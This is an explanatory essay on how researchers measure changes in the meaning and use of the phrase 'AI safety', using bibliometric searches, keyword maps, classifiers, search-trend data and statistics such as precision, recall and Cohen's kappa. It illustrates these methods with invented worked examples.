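# Measuring how the meaning and use of "AI safety" have changed

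## The phrase "AI safety" and what a change in its use would mean

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from doing harm. People in the field disagree about which harms it covers. Some use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophes from very capable systems, such as people losing control of them, someone using them to kill on a large scale, or human extinction. Others use it to mean preventing any harm an AI system might do, including a lending program treating one group of applicants worse than another or a chatbot insulting its user.

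The wider use of "AI safety" became prominent after ChatGPT was released. Albergotti (2024) wrote in the Semafor article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that, for most of the previous decade, the phrase had been used by a small group worried about largely theoretical catastrophes. People who studied biased algorithms or surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. By 2024 the phrase covered nearly every possible downside of automation, including which ethnicities an image generator should depict. Some of the people who had used it in the older way regard this change as a loss, usually called dilution.

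Whether the use of "AI safety" has changed is partly a question of fact. Several groups have tried to answer this question or similar ones by counting research papers, company documents, news stories and web searches. Their counts differ enormously, largely because the groups started from different definitions.

### The catastrophic sense and the broader ones

In its catastrophic sense, "AI safety" means preventing loss of control, mass harm or extinction from advanced AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this sense is as old as the phrase, and they collect examples. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of the field, justified its work on the grounds that AI systems might have incentives that "catastrophically conflict" with what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues defined "The AI Safety Problem" in 2024 as a threat to humanity's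 survival or a risk of its permanent disempowerment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that the Wikipedia article on AI safety gave a definition broad enough to cover any accident or misuse, then added that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a much wider definition, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on algorithmic bias, breaches of privacy and misinformation then counts, as does work on AI-assisted terrorism. They do not offer this as a description of how people talk. They suspect that many researchers would agree with the definition if asked, but would go on speaking and acting as though the field were about catastrophe. Philosophers call the rule people think they follow when they apply a word the manifest concept,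 and the rule they actually follow the operative concept. Anyone measuring what "AI safety" has come to mean should therefore look at how people use it, and treat the definitions on official websites with some suspicion.

One early and influential sense fits neither description. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when people specify the wrong objective for a machine learning system, train it carelessly or make some other mistake in building it. The paper notes that public discussions often used "AI safety" for the task of reducing this accident risk. It strongly supports work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but sets that work aside as a different class of problem. Its definition of an accident includes harms that are not catastrophic, but excludes discrimination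 by a system that works exactly as its owners intended.

David Krueger, a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, treats that paper as an example of a deliberate effort to make concern about extinction look legitimate. In the post *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger recalls that people with this concern adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to bundle it with things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The effort succeeded well enough that some of them later promoted a narrower phrase, "AI existential safety", to counter the dilution. Krueger thinks "AI safety" has since become shorthand for the existential kind again, though it also covers a larger set of concerns. This is the recollection of one member of the community in question. Still, if Krueger is even roughly right, the phrase widened years before ChatGPT and has partly narrowed again, so a comparison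 of two years chosen for convenience could miss both changes.

The best-known complaint about the wider usage comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that extinction and bias are different risks, that people usually think better about different problems when they keep them apart, and that the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" needs a different name from that of getting banks to lend fairly. Yudkowsky also guessed that most people in the field of AI bias scorn the risk of extinction and widen whatever word the anti-extinction effort uses in order to end that effort.

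Alondra Nelson, who led the White House work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave Albergotti the opposite history. She said academic researchers first defined the problem of safe algorithmic systems, and trust and safety teams at technology companies built on their work, which "always included a broad definition of safety". In her account, the British government changed the scope in 2023, when its new AI Safety Institute tried to confine it to technical problems of future advanced systems. American policy stayed broad, with attention to consumer fraud against older people and the algorithmic surveillance of workers.

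These two histories conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky is talking about a phrase and Nelson mostly about a body of work. Trust and safety teams could have dealt with fraud and harassment for years without anybody calling it "AI safety", in which case Nelson's history would be true but would not answer Yudkowsky's complaint. His complaint has a weakness too, since other people have no reason to adopt a special meaning for two ordinary English words just because a small circle used them that way.

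How the meaning appears to have changed also depends on where one starts. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from safety science, the engineering discipline behind the international standards for safety-related electronics and for cars. On its dominant definition, a system is safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Against that baseline, systemic injustice and human extinction are both additions to the concept of safety, so the meaning that Yudkowsky wants to protect is itself an addition. Fearnley and Habli call the inclusion of new kinds of harm horizontal creep, and the inclusion of milder harms, such as effects on mental wellbeing, vertical creep. They decline to judge whether the expansion is progress, because it can draw attention to overlooked suffering but can also trivialise severe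 cases. Their baseline is defensible for the concept of safety, but somebody who followed only the phrase "AI safety" would start elsewhere and could well see drift in the opposite direction.

By June 2024, the phrase had become like "election integrity", a goal everyone claims to support while meaning different things by it, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024). Official usage has settled on a wide scope. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, unreliable systems, loss of control, the labour market and human autonomy.

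### Four claims about change

The word "dilution" tends to carry four claims at once:

1. People use the phrase "AI safety" more often than they did.
2. The phrase covers kinds of thing it did not cover before. Call this broadening.
3. The catastrophic sense makes up a smaller share of all uses of the phrase. Only this is dilution in the strict sense.
4. People use the phrase in the catastrophic sense less often, in absolute terms.

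Let *N* be the number of times people use the phrase "AI safety" in some period, and *c* the number of those uses in the catastrophic sense. The catastrophic share is *c*/*N*, and dilution is a fall in this share from one period to another.

In an invented example, 100 papers use the phrase in an early year, 80 of them in the catastrophic sense. Some years later 2,000 papers use it, 400 of them in the catastrophic sense. The catastrophic share has fallen from 80% to 20%, which is dilution on any reading, even though the number of papers using that sense has grown fivefold. Total use grew twentyfold, so the new share is 5/20, or a quarter, of the old one. In general, the share falls whenever total use grows by a larger factor than catastrophic use, and it can fall steeply while the catastrophic literature grows quickly.

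The other combinations are also possible. Each invented case below starts with 80 catastrophic uses out of 100 and with the phrase covering two kinds of thing.

| Later situation | Phrase used more? | Broadening? | Dilution? | Fewer catastrophic uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 2,000 uses, five kinds of thing | yes | yes | yes, to 20% | no |
| 900 of 1,000 uses, five kinds of thing | yes | yes | no, share rises to 90% | no |
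| 40 of 100 uses, two kinds of thing | no | no | yes, to 40% | yes |
| 40 of 50 uses, two kinds of thing | no | no | no, share stays at 80% | yes |

Three of the claims are linked arithmetically, because *c* is the catastrophic share multiplied by *N*. If catastrophic uses fall while total use holds steady or grows, the share must fall. If the share falls while total use holds steady or shrinks, catastrophic uses must fall, as in the case of 40 out of 100. Each inference needs two facts, so evidence for one claim alone does not generally settle any of the others. A chart of the phrase's rising popularity is not evidence of dilution, and neither is a list of new topics filed under it.

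The complaints concern different claims. Yudkowsky's request for separate names is an objection to broadening, and it would be fair even if nine in ten uses still referred to catastrophe. Yudkowsky's suspicion that somebody is trying to kill anti-extinction work is a prediction about absolute numbers, so a fivefold increase would count against it. The worry that readers who see the phrase will no longer think of catastrophe is about the share of uses that refer to it.

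*c* is hard to fill in because many uses are unclear. A paper about stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon might be meant to prevent mass casualties, or only to spare a company embarrassment. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 later papers clearly use the phrase in the catastrophic sense and 300 could be read either way. The catastrophic share is then between 20% and 35%, and a single published percentage would hide how the 300 were classified.

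The other complication is that people may change their words while their concerns stay the same. Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis already noted that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the popular name for technical work on existential risk, and the post describes some later rebranding as "AI security" after opponents of the field tied "safety" to "wokeness". Each such change lowers *c* even if no researcher changes subject. The catastrophic share of a phrase can therefore fall while the effort to prevent catastrophe grows.

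### What each kind of data records

Four kinds of data come up in the attempts to measure all this, and they record different things.

The most direct measure is a count of papers that contain the phrase. A researcher gives a bibliographic database a search string, the exact words to match, and the database returns every paper with those words in the title, abstract or keywords. This count comes close to *N* for academic writing. It does not give *c*, because the database matches only the wording, and a person or a program still has to read each paper to tell which sense of the phrase it uses.

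Another method uses a classifier, a program that here labels each paper as safety or not safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, runs one over a very large collection of scholarly articles. Its broad definition of AI safety research covers work on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world, and explicitly includes robustness, explainability and undesired bias. A narrow definition covers only work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. Silva and Oduro (2026) use one in *Whose Safety?*, under a heading that calls definitions a design choice. They put robustness and explanation for narrow or deployed models in a separate class.

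Both kinds of classifier select papers by topic, not by whether they use the phrase. ETO can count an article on why an image classifier fails in fog as safety research even if the article never uses the phrase "AI safety". It does not count an article that uses the phrase only in a final paragraph on broader impact, because it requires safety to be the main subject. The number of papers that a classifier selects is therefore neither *N* nor *c*. It could double without any change in how people use the phrase, or stay the same while the phrase's meaning changed completely. ETO cautions that readers with a more specific understanding of AI safety may find that the figures describe a different body of research from the one they have in mind.

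A search can also end up counting papers on a topic rather than uses of the phrase. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers to show that AI safety research has always had wide concerns, and it is the most systematic academic support for a position like Nelson's. Its search combined a term such as "machine learning" with any word beginning *safe*, *robust* or *align*, and readers then weeded the results. The largest group of papers they kept deals with noise and outliers in data. This is good evidence that engineers have long worked on making AI systems reliable, but it doesn't show whether they, or anyone else at the time, called that work "AI safety", because the search could match papers that never used the phrase.

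Running text, meaning the sentences of documents such as a company's web pages, can show a change of meaning most directly. An analyst can check whether "safety" appears near "extinction" or "harmful content", and can track how a single author, such as OpenAI, uses the word over the years. However, one company's documents are evidence only about that company.

Public searches are the least informative about meaning, because a search for "ai safety" doesn't show which sense the person has in mind. Google's *FAQ about Google Trends data* explains that the tool takes a sample of searches, divides the number for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 100. A falling line therefore means a falling share of searches, as the Google News Initiative warns in its training for journalists. Suppose 1,000 searches in a million are for the phrase at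 its peak, and some years later 1,500 in three million are. The line drops from 100 to 50 although the number of searches has risen by half. Terms with few searches appear as 0, and the random noise that Google adds for privacy is most visible when interest is low, so the early data for a specialist phrase may be little more than noise.

Google Trends also lets users look up either a "term", which tracks the words themselves, or a "topic", which groups spelling variations, other languages and different names for the same thing. Google's *15 tips for getting the most out of Google Trends* recommends using a topic where possible. That is bad advice for anyone studying how the use of a particular phrase has changed, because a topic can merge the names whose rise and fall they want to measure.

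### Errors, agreement and denominators

Precision and recall are two measures of the quality of a classifier's counts. Precision is the fraction of the selected items that belong in the category, and recall is the fraction of the items in the category that the classifier selects. Suppose a corpus, or fixed collection of texts, contains 1,000 papers, of which 100 are about safety. If a classifier selects 120 papers and 90 of them are about safety, its precision is 90/120, or 75%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%.

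A classifier with respectable figures like these can still distort a trend. The one in the example wrongly selected 30 of the 900 other papers, or one in thirty. In an earlier year when only 10 of 1,000 papers were about safety, a classifier with the same error rates would find 9 of the 10 and wrongly select 33 of the other 990, for a total of 42. The true number of safety papers grew tenfold, from 10 to 100, but the classifier's count rose less than threefold, from 42 to 120. When a subject starts out rare, false positives inflate the early years most, and a precision figure from one year does not carry over to another.

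People who build classifiers have to decide which kind of error they prefer. Silva and Oduro favoured recall by instructing the language model in their first screening stage to keep doubtful papers, because a second stage could remove a wrongly kept paper but could not recover a dropped one. ETO built its classifier from many small rules and accepted only rules with a precision of at least 74%. That figure applies to the individual rules, not to the finished classifier.

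Both measures also depend on what "belongs" means. If only 20 of the 90 correct papers above concern catastrophic risk, the same selection of 120 papers has a precision of 75% under a broad definition of AI safety and about 17% under one limited to catastrophic risk.

People have to supply the correct labels for papers, and they disagree. The reliability of their labels can be checked by having two people label the same papers and counting how often they match, but this overstates how reliable they are when one label is much more common than the other, because they would often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Suppose two people each mark 90 papers out of 100 as safety and agree on 84 of the 100. The agreement expected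 by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11, which is barely better than guessing in those proportions. If each had marked half the papers as safety, chance agreement would be 0.5 and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68.

Silva and Oduro compared two language models on whether safety or ethics was a real goal of a paper or a side note. The models agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46, because safety or ethics counts as a real goal in 77% of the screened papers and much of the agreement could be due to chance. Even a high kappa shows only that two labellers apply a rule similarly, and both may make the same mistake.

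Finally, a subject's share of papers depends on the denominator, the total number of papers. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so a subject with a constant share would have nearly tripled its number of papers. Silva and Oduro therefore report shares. On a larger scale, ETO found that articles on safety, broadly defined, grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2% of AI research, because AI research as a whole was growing too.

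But that percentage is a share of all AI articles, and measuring dilution requires a share of all uses of the phrase. In the invented example, 80 of the 100 papers that used the phrase in the early year were about catastrophic risk, and 400 of 2,000 were in the later year. If the world produced 10,000 AI papers in the early year and 50,000 in the later one, the papers about catastrophic risk stayed at 0.8% of AI research, while their share of the papers that use "AI safety" fell from 80% to 20%.

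## Counting papers by search words

The quickest way to estimate *N*, the number of uses of "AI safety", is to search a database of scholarly papers for the phrase. In a bibliometric study like this, researchers choose a database, write a search string, remove accidental matches, and plot the remaining papers by year, keyword and citation. Choices at each step can change the result.

### From database to chart

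In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) tried three databases and judged Google Scholar large but uneven in quality, Web of Science short of papers on a young field, and Scopus a good compromise. They warned that a lot of interesting work never reaches peer-reviewed outlets and appears, at best, as preprints or on blogs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its work, for security reasons. A count from Scopus or Web of Science therefore probably includes too few uses of "AI safety" that refer to catastrophe. The count can also rise without any growth in the research, if people who used to write about extinction on forums begin sending the same arguments to journals.

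Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, show how much work it takes to build a careful search string. They wanted to find core research on AI, including papers that never use the term. They first searched Web of Science for "artificial intelligence", which returned 24,807 records. Many were about applying AI in some industry, so they kept only the 9,422 records in eight computing and robotics categories, reviewed the titles and abstracts, and deleted another 818. They added papers from 19 specialist journals, collected the most common keywords from both sets, and arrived at 214 candidate search terms, which they tested and refined. Adding terms to the list raises recall but tends to lower precision.

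Adding search terms is useful for mapping a field but misleading for studying a phrase. With each added term, the count depends less on which papers say "AI safety" and more on which papers the researcher thinks are about it.

A common shortcut for handling false hits is to read a sample of the results and estimate precision, the fraction that belongs. Recall is much harder to check because the missing papers are not in the results.

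These studies often include a map of words as well as a chart of papers per year. A program called VOSviewer draws the map by placing words close together when they tend to occur in the same papers.

### One phrase in one database

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, came closest to counting *N*. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI", with no limit on the year, and found 608 documents as of 20 June 2025.

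| Year | Documents |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 |
| 2011–2016 | 13 |
| 2017 | 10 |
| 2018 | 19 |
| 2019 | 31 |
| 2020 | 38 |
| 2021 | 47 |
| 2022 | 45 |
| 2023 | 86 |
| 2024 | 198 |
| 2025, to 20 June | 120 |

Documents from 2021 onwards make up 81.58% of the total. Azmi and colleagues describe this period as the last five years, though it is closer to four and a half. The figure reflects the popularity of two phrases in one database. It is not compared with the growth of AI research in general, so it does not show whether "AI safety" grew faster.

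The keyword map closely links "existential risk", "superintelligence" and "value alignment". It also has a cluster on ethics and governance, and technical terms such as "robustness" and "adversarial attacks". By 2025, "AI safety" clearly covered several kinds of topic. But the map pools all the years, so it cannot show whether the phrase covered fewer in 2017.

Azmi and colleagues report that 40.30% of the papers are in computer science and 14.44% are in engineering. These percentages are actually shares of all subject filings, because Scopus can file one paper under several subjects. Computer science has 455 of the 608 papers, or 75%. They also give the citation total as 3,971 in one place and 6,071 in another, and only the first is consistent with their reported average of 6.53 citations per paper.

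Azmi and colleagues say that they removed unrelated documents, but their list of the 20 most cited papers includes a review of methods for estimating the state of aircraft batteries, a paper on generating realistic traffic scenarios, and a proposal for a safety test for intelligent vehicles. It also includes a paper on explainable AI, which presumably matched the search because its framework has the acronym SAFE-AI.

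The acronym is a false hit whatever the question, but whether the traffic paper is one depends on the question. It is a false hit in a count of research on the safety of advanced AI. But if its abstract uses the phrase "AI safety", it matched on a genuine use of the phrase and is a good example of broadening. A researcher who removes such papers to get a purer picture of the field discards evidence that the phrase has spread.

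### Thirteen strings under one heading

Juric and colleagues searched more broadly, using 13 search strings to cover 1985 to 2019. One string was the pair of phrases that Azmi and colleagues later used. The others covered topics that Juric and colleagues regarded as parts of AI safety, including explainability, fairness, privacy, AI policy and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. They adjusted the strings on Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant, then ran them on all three databases. For every string except the one on privacy, they searched all fields of the record, not just titles, abstracts and keywords.

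Their main result is that research has increased significantly since 2015. They chart the topics separately and do not state a total. They found that interpretability, together with explainable AI, contributed more to the growth than any other topic. Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success, got much less attention.

The keywords "machine learning" and "classification" are among the most common in the papers that Juric and colleagues collected, occurring 3,052 and 2,089 times. "Decision trees", "fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms" occur between 700 and 1,100 times each. Juric and colleagues suggest that fuzzy systems are emerging as a supplement to deep learning, but the result may instead come from their search string for interpretability. It matches any record that contains "artificial intelligence" and either "interpretable"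 or "interpretability". People who build rule-based models have long advertised them as easy to interpret, so the string would collect their papers even if the work had nothing to do with AI safety.

The 90% figure does not rule this out, because it measures whether papers fit a topic, not whether the topic belongs to AI safety. The requirement also led Juric and colleagues to leave out some topics, such as verifiability, because they could not find a search string that gave clean results.

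Their charts also don't isolate the catastrophic sense of "AI safety", because the search string for AI ethics includes "existential risk" and "superintelligence" along with "machine ethics" and "good AI". A paper on human extinction therefore counts toward the ethics line, while a paper on interpretable credit scoring counts toward the technical AI safety line.

### A search followed by reading

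Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used a broad search but relied on people to decide what belonged. A record had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning with *safe*, *robust* or *align*, and a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train", "deploy" or "delete". They ran this query on Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023, and got 2,666 papers. To catch influential work outside those databases, they also used snowball sampling, following citations from eleven seed papers to find 117 more.

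They then rejected any paper that was not primarily about AI, whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, or whose contribution was too specific to one application to be useful elsewhere. They applied these rules first to titles and abstracts and then to full texts, which left 383 papers, about one in seven.

The number of papers per year in this set grows from 2016, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute partly to the spread of deep learning. Their VOSviewer map of terms that occur at least ten times in titles and abstracts has four clusters. The largest is about the motives for the research, with terms about people, health, society, trust and accountability. The second is about reinforcement learning under safety constraints. The third is about supervised learning, mostly classification, and includes methods such as support vector machines and random forests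 and problems such as noisy data. The fourth is about adversarial attacks and defences.

They use this to argue for an inclusive view of AI safety, as a continuation of the safety engineering practised in aviation or medicine. They think that tying the field to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety from another angle, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who reject predictions of existential risk. They say they do not mean to downplay existential risk.

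Those reasons concern consequences, and they would be just as strong if the review had found only papers on extinction. The maps do offer evidence about the literature, but they also partly reflect how the search was done. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh find "robust" among the most prominent words in the papers they reviewed, but a paper had to contain one of three word stems to be included, and *robust* was one of them. Papers that discuss existential risk directly fall into the least common of their eight types of risk, which may reflect where people publish on that subject as much as how much they write. They acknowledge that they left out most preprints and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

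### Stanford's count of responsible AI

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts papers from a fixed set of venues instead of a whole database. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the latest edition, covers papers accepted at six leading conferences: four on AI in general (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) and two on the ethics and fairness of AI (AIES and FAccT). The AI Index staff identified papers by keywords related to responsible AI, using a method described in an appendix, and tracked four subtopics: privacy and data governance, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and security and safety.

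Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter counts 1,521 papers in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 in 2024. Its *Responsible AI* (2025) reported a steeper rise of 28.8% the year before. Security and safety was the largest subtopic in 2025, with 641 papers, up 23%. Fairness had 462, transparency 405 and privacy 248. These add up to 1,756 because a paper can count under more than one subtopic. The 2026 chapter calls security and safety the fastest-growing area. It added the most papers, but privacy grew faster in percentage terms, at 33%.

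Papers on responsible AI made up about 8% of accepted papers at the general conferences in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. So most of the growth in the number of these papers comes from the conferences accepting more papers overall.

Stanford HAI defines safety in terms of risks to people's physical and mental wellbeing, the environment, political systems and human rights. Its example is an industrial control system that switches to manual operation when something looks wrong. Its definition of security includes protection against ordinary cyberattacks. The 641 papers therefore do not measure use of "AI safety" in the catastrophic sense.

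Nearly everything presented at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) should count as responsible AI on a generous reading, but the keywords selected only 67% of its papers in 2025. Some of the rest may be off topic, though many probably discuss responsible AI in words that were not on the list.

### Hard cases

Applying the three database searches to the four awkward papers below makes their differences clearer. The first is an invented paper that uses machine learning to predict road accidents. The second is an invented paper on reward hacking that doesn't contain the phrase "AI safety". The third is a real paper, M. G. Rodd's *Safe AI—is this possible?*, published in an engineering journal in 1995. The fourth is an invented paper from the 1990s about the safe operation of an expert system, a program built from hand-written rules, in a chemical plant.

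| Paper | "AI safety" or "safe AI" in Scopus | The 13 strings | The broad search, then reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting road accidents | missed, unless the abstract adds one of the phrases | missed, unless it mentions, say, "explainable" | found, then probably rejected as too specific |
| Reward hacking | missed | found, if the record also contains "AI" | found only if the record has a word such as "safe", "robust" or "aligned", or if a seed paper leads to it |
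| Rodd, 1995 | found | found | found if the record has a word such as "system", after which readers decide |
| Expert system in a chemical plant | missed | missed, unless it also matches a topic string | missed, unless the record also says "artificial intelligence" or a similar term |

The reward-hacking paper is the most worrying miss, because it deals with a central problem in the literature on catastrophic risk. Juric and colleagues do search for reward hacking, using the synonyms "wireheading", "reward tampering" and "reward gaming", but their search would still miss a paper that calls the same behaviour "specification gaming". Longer lists, such as the 114-keyword filter that Roytburg and Miller use, reduce this problem but don't remove it. Classifiers trained on labelled examples are another way to address it.

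The opposite danger is reading too much into a match. Azmi and colleagues conclude from Rodd's paper that Rodd initiated the study of AI safety. But the next paper in their data dates from 2011, sixteen years later, and an isolated match is weak evidence of a founding. The invented expert-system paper could be about exactly the same worries as Rodd's and would not appear if it used other words.

### New work or a new label

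Suppose *W* papers a year are about some subject and a fraction *p* of them use the phrase "AI safety". Ignoring false hits, a search for the phrase returns *W* × *p* papers a year. The growth factor of this count is therefore the growth factor of *W* multiplied by the growth factor of *p*.

In an invented example, 1,000 papers on robustness appear in an early year, and 1% of them mention "AI safety", so the search finds 10. Some years later there are 1,500 such papers and 10% mention it, so the search finds 150. The count has risen fifteenfold, but the amount of research has grown by only half. The remaining factor of ten comes from researchers applying a new label to the kind of work they already did. Authors have ordinary reasons for relabelling, such as a new funding programme or a workshop with the phrase in its title, and some may sincerely come to see their work differently.

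The number of documents that Azmi and colleagues counted rose from 19 in 2018 to 86 in 2023, a factor of about 4.5. Over the same years, ETO's broad count of safety articles rose by 312%, a factor of about 4.1. Use of the phrase therefore grew only slightly faster than the broad body of research, which suggests that relabelling was not the main cause of growth before 2024. The evidence is thin, because the two counts use different databases and the first starts from only 19 documents. The overall ratio could also hide two opposite changes, if robustness researchers were adopting the phrase while researchers worried about extinction were switching to "alignment". The comparison also ends just before the count of documents jumped from 86 to 198 in a single year.

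Splitting the count by discipline would help show whether "AI safety" is spreading to older fields or the original community is simply writing more. If the term is spreading, engineering, medicine and energy should make up a growing share of the matches. If the original community is writing more, the shares should hold roughly steady. Azmi and colleagues give subjects only for the whole period, but the extra searches are easy to run. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) used a similar method to count AI papers per year in each science, combining a list of AI terms with Web of Science subject categories. The main weakness is that databases often assign subjects by journal, as Scopus does in the data that Azmi and colleagues used, so a paper on superintelligence in an engineering journal counts as engineering.

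The keywords that appear alongside "AI safety" are better evidence of its meaning than counts of the phrase alone. For each year, one could count how many papers with the phrase also have keywords such as "existential risk" or "superintelligence", and how many have "robustness" or "safety engineering". A falling proportion of the first kind would be some evidence of dilution, but not conclusive, because vocabulary changes. A recent paper about losing control of AI may discuss deceptive models and never mention superintelligence, so a fixed list of keywords would undercount the catastrophic sense in later years and exaggerate any decline.

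The most direct test of relabelling is to take an established topic with a stable name and measure what fraction of its papers use the phrase "AI safety" each year, which gives an estimate of *p*. "Adversarial examples" would be a suitable topic, since Juric and colleagues found it by searching for only those two words. If 2% of its papers mentioned "AI safety" in 2018 and 20% did in 2025, the phrase would have spread to an existing line of work. Someone would still have to read the papers to learn what their authors meant by it.

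## A classifier trained on a broad definition

A paper on reward hacking usually cites other papers on reward hacking, even if it never uses the phrase "AI safety". In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the think tank that runs ETO, used citations to look for safety research without depending entirely on its vocabulary. ETO later trained a classifier on titles and abstracts, and its output is the source of an often-repeated estimate that safety makes up 2% of AI research.

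### Safety research in citation clusters

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for research on three topics using CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters based on citations. Robustness research is meant to keep systems working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Interpretability research is meant to explain what happens inside a model. In reward learning, a system infers its goal from people, because designers often find the goal hard to write down.

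Toner and Acharya began with 25 keywords, including "adversarial example", "explainab*" and "specification gaming". A cluster qualified if at least 5% of its papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. The 5% threshold could be low because a few papers with keywords were enough to identify a cluster, and the citations then brought in papers that used other words. Forty-two clusters qualified. Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster and dropped those in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant, which left eight.

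| Topic | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers, from their estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | about 92% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | about 84% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | about 72% |

The last column is approximate. Each cluster's estimate has a margin of ±10 percentage points. The main text also gives 81% for one reward-learning cluster, while an appendix gives 56%. Using the appendix's figures lowers the share for reward learning to about 63%.

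The eight clusters hold 15,197 papers, about 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in clusters that consist mostly of AI research. Toner and Acharya concluded that safety may be less than 1% of AI research, but cautioned that many relevant papers are probably in clusters they did not select.

Toner and Acharya describe one such cluster, with 1,268 papers on AI risk, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. They judged 41% of its papers relevant, just above their threshold, but put it in an appendix because it was not mainly technical research on one of the three topics. Its second most cited work is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, followed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Adding the cluster would raise the total only to about 0.9%. Still, their count of AI safety research omitted the only cluster they describe that deals directly with the dangers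 of superintelligence. The count included reward learning, although they thought much of that work aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users.

Nobody can simply extend the study to later years, because the map has changed. CSET rebuilt it before the study came out, and ETO has since changed the method again. As ETO explains in *Big changes to the Map of Science*, it now groups papers that both cite one another and have similar text. The new clusters do not match the old ones one to one.

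### What ETO counts as safety

ETO's broad definition centers on systems working as intended with minimal side effects. To apply it, ETO listed what the definition ordinarily includes and excludes.

| Ordinarily included | Ordinarily excluded |
|---|---|
| Robustness to attacks, noise or unfamiliar data | Most research on privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Explainability | Theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics requires |
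| Undesired bias, and methods for building a specific idea of fairness into a system | Responsible production of training data, unless it affects how the deployed system behaves |
| Specifying goals, and alignment with human values and intentions | Research agendas |
| Monitoring, control and testing of deployed systems | Polls of researchers and counts of papers |
| Governance, user training and developer practices that affect a system's performance or side effects | Use of AI for safety in other domains, such as crime prevention |

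ETO uses two further rules to decide what counts as a side effect. If the makers of a system have not stated their intentions, ETO assumes that they do not intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn, so it can treat illegal discrimination by a credit-scoring program as an unwanted effect. The effect must also follow directly from what the deployed system does, so an article on how large-scale use of AI might eventually destabilise certain governments would not count.

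ETO's definition is broad, but it omits some work that a narrow one covers. It tends to leave out public policy research and papers that mainly reframe a problem or set questions for future work. Much early writing about catastrophic risk took that form. Taken literally, the exclusion of research agendas might rule out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lays out problems for others to solve.

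The definition also differs from CSET's earlier usage. Toner and Acharya wrote that "AI safety" had "come to refer primarily to technical research" on avoiding unintended behaviour, as opposed to legal, political or social research. ETO's 2023 definition includes user training and some governance work. This is a small example of the term broadening within one institution, though the two projects had different purposes. Other people who count papers define the field differently. The LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* treats explainability and fairness as related to safety but not part of it.

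### From labelled articles to a classifier

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its corpus, staff began building the classifier by reading the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marking each one as safety or not. The set mixed AI articles with recent papers from conferences, workshops and code repositories connected to safety, so it was not a random sample of all AI research.

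A few thousand labels are not many for training a classifier, and labelling more articles by hand would have been expensive, so ETO used a technique called weak supervision. It added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 labelling functions, which are small rules that each vote on whether an article is about safety. Sixty-nine of them match words, patterns or dates in an article's record, and the other 14 use groups of articles with similar wording. Each function had to reach at least 74% precision on hand-labelled articles. An article received about five votes on average, and software combined them into a "weak" label, which is unreliable for a single article but useful in bulk. ETO then trained a statistical model on the weak labels and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its corpus.

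"English-language" here means the article has an English title or abstract. A separate classifier first identifies which articles are about AI, and the safety classifier is not run on any safety paper that the first one rejects.

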